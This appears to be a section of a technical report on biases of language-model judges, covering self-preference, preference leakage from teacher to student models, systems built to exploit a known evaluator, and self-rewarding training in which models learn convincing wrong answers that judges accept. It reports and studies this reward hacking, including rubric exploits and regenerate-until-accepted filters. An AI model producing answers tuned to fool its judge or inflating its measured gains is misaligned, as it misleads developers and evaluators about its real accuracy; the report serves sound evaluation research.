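As noted earlier, the rise in pass rate from a baseline (1) to a new system (2) equals the real gain multiplied by the baseline's t − f, plus two terms for changes in the judge's error rates. The change in t, t₂ − t₁, is multiplied by the new system's share of right answers, and the change in f, f₂ − f₁, by its share of wrong answers.

Suppose the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.20 on a baseline with a true score of 0.60. The developer then fine-tunes the system on answers the judge wrote. The true score rises to 0.65, but the new answers also read more like the judge's own, so t rises to 0.94 and f to 0.32.

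| Part of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Real gain, scaled down | 0.70 × 0.05 | 3.5 |
| Judge accepts more of the right answers | 0.65 × 0.04 | 2.6 |
| Judge accepts more of the wrong answers | 0.35 × 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Reported gain | 0.723 − 0.620 | 10.3 |

About two-thirds of the reported gain is spurious. (Scaling the real gain by the new system's error rates would shift the split slightly, to 3.1, 2.4 and 4.8 points.) Correcting the new pass rate with the baseline's calibration increases the error, because it magnifies the spurious part too, giving (0.723 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.747, an apparent gain of almost 15 points. The evaluator gets the correct pass rate, 0.65, only by measuring t and f on the new system's own outputs.

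If a judge is equally lenient towards two versions of its own model, both scores may be too high, but the leniency does not change the measured gain between them. The gain is distorted when the judge scores the new system more leniently than the baseline. The judge may favour answers from its own model or from a model that learned from its outputs. Developers may also tune a system to a judge they know.

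### Judges that score their own answers

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compares judges' choices with people's. In one example, GPT-4 chose its own answer, although people preferred one from the much smaller Vicuna-13B. The paper suggests that familiarity is the cause. A model's own text has low perplexity for it, meaning the model assigns the wording high probability, and judges may favor such text even when they have no information about who wrote it.

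*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on medicine. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank the other seven judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear to favor itself merely because it writes good answers.

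On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the others did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The published win rates also imply the average ranks in this table:

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Rank from the other judges | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
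| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | +0.00 |

The rank biases are not fully comparable. The other judges placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus's bias could hardly have exceeded 1, and it was close to that. Ranks are also zero-sum, so a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. This would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 if all the judges were equally biased.

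The last column compares rubric scores instead of ranks. Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers, so it must be a strict marker in general. An evaluator who looked only at Terra's scores would miss that it favours its own answers, which inflates a gain in a way that marking every answer strictly does not.

Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. The main experiment hid them, and revealing them on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Removing the rubric on a sample of 100 questions left it at 1.26. In 200 consultations between the models and a simulated patient, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear relation to the length of the conversation. The study covers 13,760 judgments in total.

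Judges also favored models from their own family. On average, they ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes judges' rankings of their own answers, so it can't isolate the effect of family. But if judges favored only their own answers, including their sibling's answers would have cut the effect to about 0.6. If the average weights all pairs of judge and answer equally, the two published figures imply a bias of about 1.4 positions toward a judge's own answer and 1.2 toward its sibling's.

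### When the judge's own answer really is better

The medical study shows that judges disagree with the panel about their own answers, but it doesn't show who is right. If one model can identify a drug interaction that the others miss, it will both mention the interaction and give higher scores to answers that mention it. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show how much t or f changes when a judge scores its own model.

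*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate judges' deserved preference for their own answers from undeserved preference. The undeserved preference persisted mainly when the judge's own answer was bad, and reasoning at length before the verdict reduced it.

A judge that can't solve a question may also be unable to recognise anyone's mistakes on it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. On questions where the judge had given a wrong or inferior answer, the study measured how likely it was to vote for that answer over a better one, then repeated the measurement with another model's equally unsuccessful answer in its place. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this second measurement, used as a baseline, accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference,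 and only about half of the findings remained statistically significant. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had a 33.5% probability of voting for its own wrong answers on a reading test, but this was 7.6 points lower than its probability of voting for other models' wrong answers.

This is the right comparison for a reported gain, because a judge that often passes every system's wrong answers has a high f but an f₂ − f₁ of zero. The reassuring average may not apply to stronger judges, though. On the open-ended questions of AlpacaEval, where a panel of other models decided which answers were better, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models had no self-preference left after the correction, while the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Roytburg and colleagues also found only limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning helps with this control in place.

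The clearest counter-case is *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), in which models checked answers against sources. The study altered one fact in a set of source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages, then all three judged every answer against the originals. When an answer repeated the planted error, the model that wrote it flagged a mistake 0.5 points less often than the other two did (with an interval for the difference from −2.7 to +1.7). On this task, f was therefore at most about three points higher when a model judged its own answers.

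Gemini flagged these errors in its own answers 6 points more often than the other models did, but it was also about 6 points stricter on their answers. Averaging over all three models removes such differences in strictness.

A model's own judge flagged 4.3 points fewer of the answers that had avoided the planted error. Selvam and Ghosh don't count this as leniency, because such answers can contain other errors and the label recorded only the planted one. People reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms and found none that were clearly false. But if most of these flags were justified, the judges that raised fewer of them were overlooking real mistakes in their own models' answers. The 25 cases were not a random sample, so they can't establish whether most of the flags were justified.

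Self-preference may depend on how much discretion the judge has, which would explain the contrast with the medical results. Whether an answer contradicts a passage doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, whereas "overall clinical judgment" leaves room for preferences about style and emphasis. Even so, Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which self-preference persisted under yes-or-no rubrics designed to be objective, so a precise rubric doesn't guarantee its removal.

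### Students of the judge

A judge can also favour a model other than itself. Developers often train a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model or a related model then judges the student, the judge may reward habits that the student copied. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each set of answers, which produced three student models, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction tuning so that the students had not already learned from another model's answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

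The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its own teacher is above the average of both teachers' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students. In one comparison, GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, which is 16.9% above the average for that student. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% gives a score of 18.4%.

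For evenly matched students, the score simply equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student. It doesn't show how far either judge is from the truth. These are the averages over both benchmarks:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
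| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama may not be neutral, despite the near-zero scores in the first row. Two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, even if both overrated these students compared with other systems. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least when measured against these human labels.

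Leakage increased steadily as the teacher's answers made up a larger share of the training data. Li and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 70%, filling the rest with human-written text or answers from other models, and found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. Leakage was also larger for subjective questions than for mathematics.

They varied the relation between the judge and the data source as well, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

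| The source of the training data is | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but another series | 2.8% |

A second generation of students therefore inherited nearly the whole effect. The last figure may understate the leakage, because the judges in that test were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Weaker judges make noisier choices, and a judge that chose at random would have a leakage score of zero.

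When asked, the judges could not recognise their students' answers better than chance. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the students did carry traces of their teachers. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini. Style explains part of the effect, but the rest may come from the content or from traces that the rewriting missed.

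Li and colleagues tested remedies on human-labeled pairs that included answers from GPT-4's student models. They measured how often the judge wrongly chose the related answer minus how often it wrongly rejected it, which is f − (1 − t) in this report's terms.

| Remedy | Remaining bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge about the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
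| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Corrections estimated from similar cases | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made much difference, and it requires a separate set of similar cases to estimate the bias. This is close to recalibrating the judge for the system it is scoring.

There is less evidence from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Results from three old models can't show how common the problem is, and most developers don't disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check.

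### Systems built around a known judge

Researchers in information retrieval have studied what happens when a search system contains the judge's own method. A search engine ranks passages by relevance and a judge labels them by relevance, so a developer can use the judge as the engine's last stage.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, describe such a case from TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations of search technology. The judge was UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to label passages for relevance. A team from Waterloo pooled results from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt similar to UMBRELA's, expressly to exploit the automatic evaluation. The resulting system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels. People had judged only 27 queries,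 so some of that gap could be noise.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and scored them with the same labels. Twelve systems exceeded 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, but scored 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that the judge and people ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. For the five best systems, the two rankings disagreed on more pairs than they agreed on (Kendall's τ was −0.40, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed).

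The near-perfect scores result from using the same labels twice. Reordering also consistently improved the systems according to people, so a judge can contribute a real gain even when its scores exaggerate it.

Suppose the developer of the baseline system from before, with a true score of 0.60, t = 0.90 and f = 0.20, adds a filter that regenerates each answer until the judge accepts it. If all questions are equally difficult and the judge's verdicts are repeatable, the true score rises from 60% to 87% (0.54 / 0.62), a gain of 27 points, but the pass rate rises from 62% to 100%, a gain of 38 points. Both t and f are now 1, so the judge can no longer distinguish this system's right answers from its wrong ones and would not register any later improvement or decline.

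Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, built a report-writing system called Crucible to probe the risk of scoring a system with a related judge. Its evaluator, Auto-ARGUE, uses a language model to check whether citations support each sentence and whether the report covers a list of key facts, or "nuggets". Crucible can run the same citation check first and drop the sentences that fail. In one TREC track, this raised the automatic judge's citation support score from 0.83 to as high as 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored at least 0.97. In another track, human annotators gave different versions 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. The two tracks used different tasks and measures, so the gap between 0.99 and 0.80 doesn't show how much the judge inflated its scores. But the judge scored the filtered versions almost the same, while the human scores varied widely between versions.

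A human-made reference doesn't prevent this if a system can predict what the reference contains. When Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the human-written list of nuggets and applied the filters, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four automatic measures. This is an extreme case, since no system would guess the whole list, but Crucible guessed some of the nuggets without help. The team compared one of the high-scoring reports with one from the basic system and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, although one member found the filtered citations more trustworthy.

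Developers may be able to raise a system's score just by knowing in general terms how it will be evaluated. Crucible's developers designed it with Auto-ARGUE in mind, and it outscored GINGER, a similar system designed for a different evaluation, by 16% to 100% depending on the measure. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from that knowledge.

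### A judge from another family

The obvious remedy is a judge unrelated to either system. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest reserving a model family for evaluation, or having several judges vote and excluding any related to the system being scored. They warn that some bias may remain because the training data of different model families overlap.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial test in *DoGMaTiQ*. They used language models to write the nuggets for scoring 59 systems, ten of which used Crucible with a Llama model. When Llama also wrote the nuggets, these ten received inflated scores, and the ranking correlated only weakly with one based on human-written nuggets (τ = 0.32). When Claude wrote the nuggets instead, the inflation disappeared and τ rose to 0.73. The researchers expect the inflation would return if Crucible also ran on Claude.

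Claude's nuggets may also have been better, which would raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to model family. The rankings from Llama's and Claude's nuggets correlated equally well (τ = 0.505) with the ranking produced when people both wrote the nuggets and matched them to the reports. Claude's nuggets did better only on a version of the measure that gives more weight to the top systems.

A judge from another model family removes the most direct forms of self-preference and leakage, provided the evaluator knows where the system's training data came from. A smaller or newer model from the same family is a poor substitute, since such models appear from the medical figures to be nearly as biased as the model itself. But models from different families also share errors, and an unrelated judge can still treat two systems unequally, as Mistral Large did with Qwen and Gemma in Fiedler's experiment.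 If the baseline is related to the new judge, the comparison may hide a real gain.

An evaluator can check for bias without any labels by having a related and an unrelated judge score both systems. If the related judge reports a gain of ten points and the other reports only four, the difference needs explaining. The comparison works only if the two judges are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a judge with a lower t − f will report a smaller gain even when neither is biased. It also can't show which judge is closer to the truth.

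Estimating the spurious part of a gain takes many reference labels for both systems. In the fine-tuning example, if people labelled 200 random answers from each system, the estimate would be 6.8 points, give or take 6.6. That is barely enough to show that the judge's error rates contributed anything to the gain.

Using a judge from a different model family doesn't prevent tuning, because developers can tune to any judge they know. Dietz and colleagues therefore recommend blind evaluation, in which the organisers keep the prompts and nuggets secret. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with metrological traceability, which requires a documented chain. An independent evaluator could provide both by documenting the judge fully, publishing the details only after scoring, and then using a different judge or new test items for the next round.

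## When the judge's verdict is the training reward

Training a system on a judge's verdicts tunes it to that judge. In self-rewarded training, the model is its own judge, so each update changes both the system and the instrument that measures it.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained the model Llama 2 70B in this loop:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
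2. The same model, now with a grading prompt, scores each answer from 0 to 5.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. If the scores are equal, the pair is dropped.
4. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.
5. The updated model starts again at step 1, in both roles.

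Before the loop started, the model learned to follow instructions from 3,200 human-written examples. It learned to grade from another 1,630 examples, for which it wrote the grading explanations. Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had. After that, the training used no new human labels.

Two rounds of self-reward raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves also preferred the later versions. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and the average answer more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own reward.

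The model also seemed to become a better judge, since its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. But those rankings covered a fixed set of answers from an existing dataset, so the increase can't show whether t and f stayed the same on the model's own new answers, which determine the reward.

Researchers already knew that optimising an imperfect reward can backfire. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained models on a "proxy" reward model and used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score rises with the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point, then declines. The proxy score keeps rising. The proxy stayed fixed in those experiments, whereas in a self-rewarding loop the judge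 changes along with the model.

### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect with an answer key that the judge never saw. The main model was Qwen3-4B and the task was GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, judged them, and trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou tested the resulting models on 1,319 separate questions and ran the experiment with three random seeds.

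Zhou deliberately had the model answer in a short format, without step-by-step reasoning, to put an easy task at the limit of its ability. This kept its accuracy near 20%, although it solves 93% of these problems when it can reason step by step.

On average, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. After three more rounds, the judge still accepted about 90% of answers, and accuracy hadn't improved.

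The judge's error rates help explain this. Before training, it accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. If all questions were equally hard, about seven in ten preference pairs would consist of two wrong answers. From such a pair, the model could learn only which mistake the judge is more likely to accept. The proportion of these pairs would be even higher if the model always got some questions right and always got others wrong.

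When the answer key supplies the reward, every pair contrasts a right answer with a wrong one. Zhou ran this as a control with the same algorithm and data. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate in this comparison rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from the reward, not from DPO.

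Zhou also had the original, untrained judge score wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model. Since this judge was frozen, the rise must have come from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, but their arithmetic was wrong.

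Inflation doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Using a calibration from before training

Suppose a developer calibrates the judge carefully before training and keeps using that calibration afterwards. The error rates below come from the mildest of Zhou's three main runs, with accuracy rounded to 0.20.

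| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate f | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Sensitivity t | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| t − f | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pass rate | 0.714 | 0.918 |
| Score corrected with the old calibration | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The new pass rate is 0.906 + 0.20 × 0.059 = 0.918. The old calibration converts this to (0.918 − 0.651) / 0.313 = 0.85. A model that hasn't improved appears to have gained 65 points, more than three times the rise in the raw pass rate. The judge's sensitivity barely changed, so a developer who rechecked the judge only on right answers would find nothing wrong.

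A fresh calibration would remove the bias, but the corrected score would be too uncertain to be useful. Dividing by 0.059 multiplies any error in the pass rate by about 17. With 1,319 test questions, the uncertainty would be ±25 points even if t and f were known exactly. If the developer estimated them from 200 right and 200 wrong answers, it would be ±61 points. Checking 400 random answers against the key, without the judge, would give ±4 points.

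### Judges from other families, and several at once

Zhou had other judges score the same model's answers. Only the first was used in the training. The figures are again from the mildest run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | t − f, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
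| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Llama's t − f fell about as sharply as the other judges' because, although it looks the most resistant, it also began to reject more correct answers. The model being judged had learned to make mistakes that convince judges in general, without training against these ones.

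Requiring judges from three families to agree helped little. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. If their verdicts on wrong answers had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 497, because each judge accepted so many. Finding judges with less correlated errors would not have solved the problem here.

Using the three-judge ensemble as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Training on Llama's verdicts alone left a 40-point gap between pass rate and accuracy, compared with 61 points for self-judging on the same 128 test questions.

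Zhou gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If all the judges respond to the same signal, how plausible an answer looks, then so does any voting rule in which an extra "accept" never counts against an answer. Making wrong answers more plausible can only raise the ensemble's false-positive rate. The argument wouldn't apply to a panel in which at least one judge checks something else, for instance by running the code.

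### How large the gap can get

From the equation for the pass rate, the gap between pass rate and true score is

p − θ = (1 − θ)f − θ(1 − t) ≤ 1 − θ

This bound only restates that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. But experiments can show how close training comes to the limit, and Zhou measured this in several settings. The limits below use the accuracy before training.

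| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, on variants of GSM8K | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When the model's accuracy was high, the gap between the judge's score and the true score was small, and on TruthfulQA the judge understated the true score. This is reassuring for tasks a model has nearly mastered, although a gap of 8.6 points is still larger than many reported gains. In the setting with that 8.6-point gap, which Zhou ran only once, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training.

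Low accuracy can also arise naturally. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs with full reasoning, and about 30% of them passed hidden tests. Zhou did no training in this experiment, and used the model's own verdicts only to select the best of several candidates. With 16 candidates, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the real one grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed the tests went from 27% to 29%. A much stronger model would be in the same position on problems it usually gets wrong, and developers have good reason to train on those problems.

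### Making the judge answer first

When told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, and the judge's own answers were right 97% of the time. The judge could still see the model's answer while working, but hiding it gave almost the same result.

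As a training reward, this blind version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. It prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics remained flat.

A judge that first answers the question independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which Zhou puts at 7%. The judge is in effect writing an answer key, so the remedy's main weakness is that the key can only be as good as the judge. When judges assessed programs, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7B judge that could solve few of the problems.

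The mathematics results probably overstate how well the method works. The model had to answer without reasoning, while the judge could solve the same problems 93% of the time, so the two had little opportunity to make the same mistakes. If both could reason, a model and its copy would presumably share many more errors. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes largely independent errors.

Some of the improvement may also come from letting the judge reason at greater length. In the Gemma experiment, a Qwen3-4B judge accepted more than 60% of wrong answers in its ordinary form and about 1% or less when it solved the problem blind. But the ordinary judge was limited to 256 tokens (word fragments) of output, while the blind judge had reasoning enabled and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The method also needs an answer that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

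### When self-rewarding works

Self-rewarding can produce real improvement if the judge starts out good enough. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer safely, with GPT-5 as the reference. They flipped some of the model's correct self-judgments to see how much error the loop could tolerate.

| Initial agreement between the model's judgments and GPT-5's | Good answers after three rounds, compared with 89.9% at the start |
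|---|---|
| 84.8% (nothing flipped) | up 2.3 points |
| 80.6% | up 0.3 points |
| 72.1% | down 13.3 points |
| 17.0% | down 78.3 points |

Much of the damage came from feedback between the model's roles as judge and trainee. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by a further 12.8 points after the first update when the model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 points when Zhu and colleagues froze the judge. Freezing the judge therefore helps, but it isn't sufficient. In Zhou's experiments, the model in training learned to fool the Llama judge and the ensemble even though both were separate from it. Randomly flipped labels may give a model less to exploit than a judge that consistently accepts a certain kind of mistake.

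The table doesn't give a safe threshold for agreement either, because the level at which training began to fail depended on the model and the task. And because 89.9% of the answers were good to begin with, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the real judge did, but it would have given the model nothing to learn from.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that the error of the self-rewarding loop shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, and that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. But the reward in their theory is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. They define failure as the model giving its most likely answer a probability of one half or less, regardless of whether that answer is right.

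Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right one with 0.35 and another wrong one with 0.25. In the ideal version of the update, each round raises these probabilities to a power greater than one, here two, and rescales them to add up to 1. Over three rounds, the probability of the leading wrong answer rises from 0.40 to 0.46, 0.58 and then 0.73, while that of the right answer falls to 0.25. Under the theory, this is a success from the second round on. If the leading answer had been right, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy from 40% to 73%.

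The theory explains how a model can improve without new information. The loop makes the model give its most frequent answer more reliably, which improves it on questions where that answer is right and makes it worse on the others. The proof also assumes that the model can reach the best update, that its confidence in its top answer never falls below some minimum, and that its top answer always leads the runner-up by a clear margin.

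A model also learns less from comparing answers as they become more alike. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size during a self-rewarding run with Llama 3.1 8B. Also taking rejected answers from the original model, and some chosen answers from a version trained one step ahead, raised the final win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which also relies on a model judge, from 19.7% to 29.4%.

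### Gains that survived an outside judge

A judge from the same company as the agent doesn't always overstate the agent's improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used judges' feedback to improve an agent's prompts without changing its weights. The agent, the model that rewrote the prompts and the judges all came from OpenAI. On 12 test tasks, the agent's score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the OpenAI judges scored it, and by 0.129 when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did.

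The comparison used only twelve tasks. If scores varied as much as in the study's main test, each gain would have an interval of about ±0.18, so the comparison can't establish which judge's scores rose more. The main test is stronger evidence that something improved, with a gain of 0.079 (interval 0.051 to 0.107) on 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimisation. Part of the reward didn't depend on opinion, since it was based on whether cited pages existed and was zero for a wrong answer. One of the researchers also labelled 48 citations without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the factual-support judge on 80% of those compared.

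The same prompts had gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select them, more than two and a half times the gain on new topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised questions and answers, but these didn't raise its score, even on the questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the selection tasks to choosing the luckiest prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge. Testing on new tasks exposes this kind of luck, but it doesn't show whether the prompts are tuned to the judge's preferences, because the same judge scored the new tasks too.

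Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, gave one model, Qwen3.5-9B, every role in a training loop for medical questions. A frozen copy writes a task and a rubric. It then writes a deliberately useless answer that satisfies as much of the rubric as possible, and an honest answer without looking at the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't win by a clear margin, the copy revises the task and the rubric. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics were exploitable. A second copy of the model then trains on the rubric scores.

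The final test was HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks and rubrics written by physicians. According to the frozen 9B judge, the full method beat ordinary training on self-written tasks by 10.3 points. The researchers then had the benchmark's official judge, GPT-5.4, grade the same answers:

| Version of the 9B model | Score from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.320 |
| Trained on self-written tasks and rubrics | 0.352 |
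| Trained with the rubric attacks and repairs | 0.475 |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the lead was 12.3 points, so the loop's own judge had not inflated it. This is better evidence than the comparison on 12 tasks, and the final score rests on criteria from outside the loop. However, the loop retrieved medical reference texts while writing and answering tasks, so it wasn't entirely closed, and without those texts the lead fell to 6.2 points. GPT-5.4 also decided whether each answer met the physicians' criteria, and its error rates on these answers have not been measured. In a third of the exploits found during training, the answer contained errors that no criterion in the rubric penalised. Physicians' rubrics may have fewer such gaps, but even an accurate judge can't detect an error that the rubric doesn't mention.

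### Better arguments without better judgments

A judge can agree well with people and still reward the wrong thing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained the 4B version of Gemma 4 to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma and judged them in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. When it preferred the same argument in both orders, its choice matched human ratings in 78.5% of cases.

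Training made the model more decisive. On ambiguous moral questions, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But the model sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% after training, 45.3% before), and it accepted users' framing of a problem slightly more often. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable, the one test with an answer key, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

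The training also made the judge less consistent, even though it made the same model more consistent when answering moral questions. On a fixed set of human-rated argument pairs, the judge failed to reach a consistent decision on 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5% before training. Where both versions of the judge reached a decision, the trained version chose the better argument as often as the original.

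Recalibrating this judge against human ratings of argument quality wouldn't help, because the ratings themselves don't match the measurand. The researchers had hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better. Training also wasn't necessary for consistency, since four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced the order effect to 2.1%.

### Tying the reward to a reference

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods on a ladder, from people judging individual answers at the bottom to the model, its rewards and its tasks all developing together at the top. According to the survey, rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. It also treats the accuracy of the feedback and the model's ability as separate things to evaluate.

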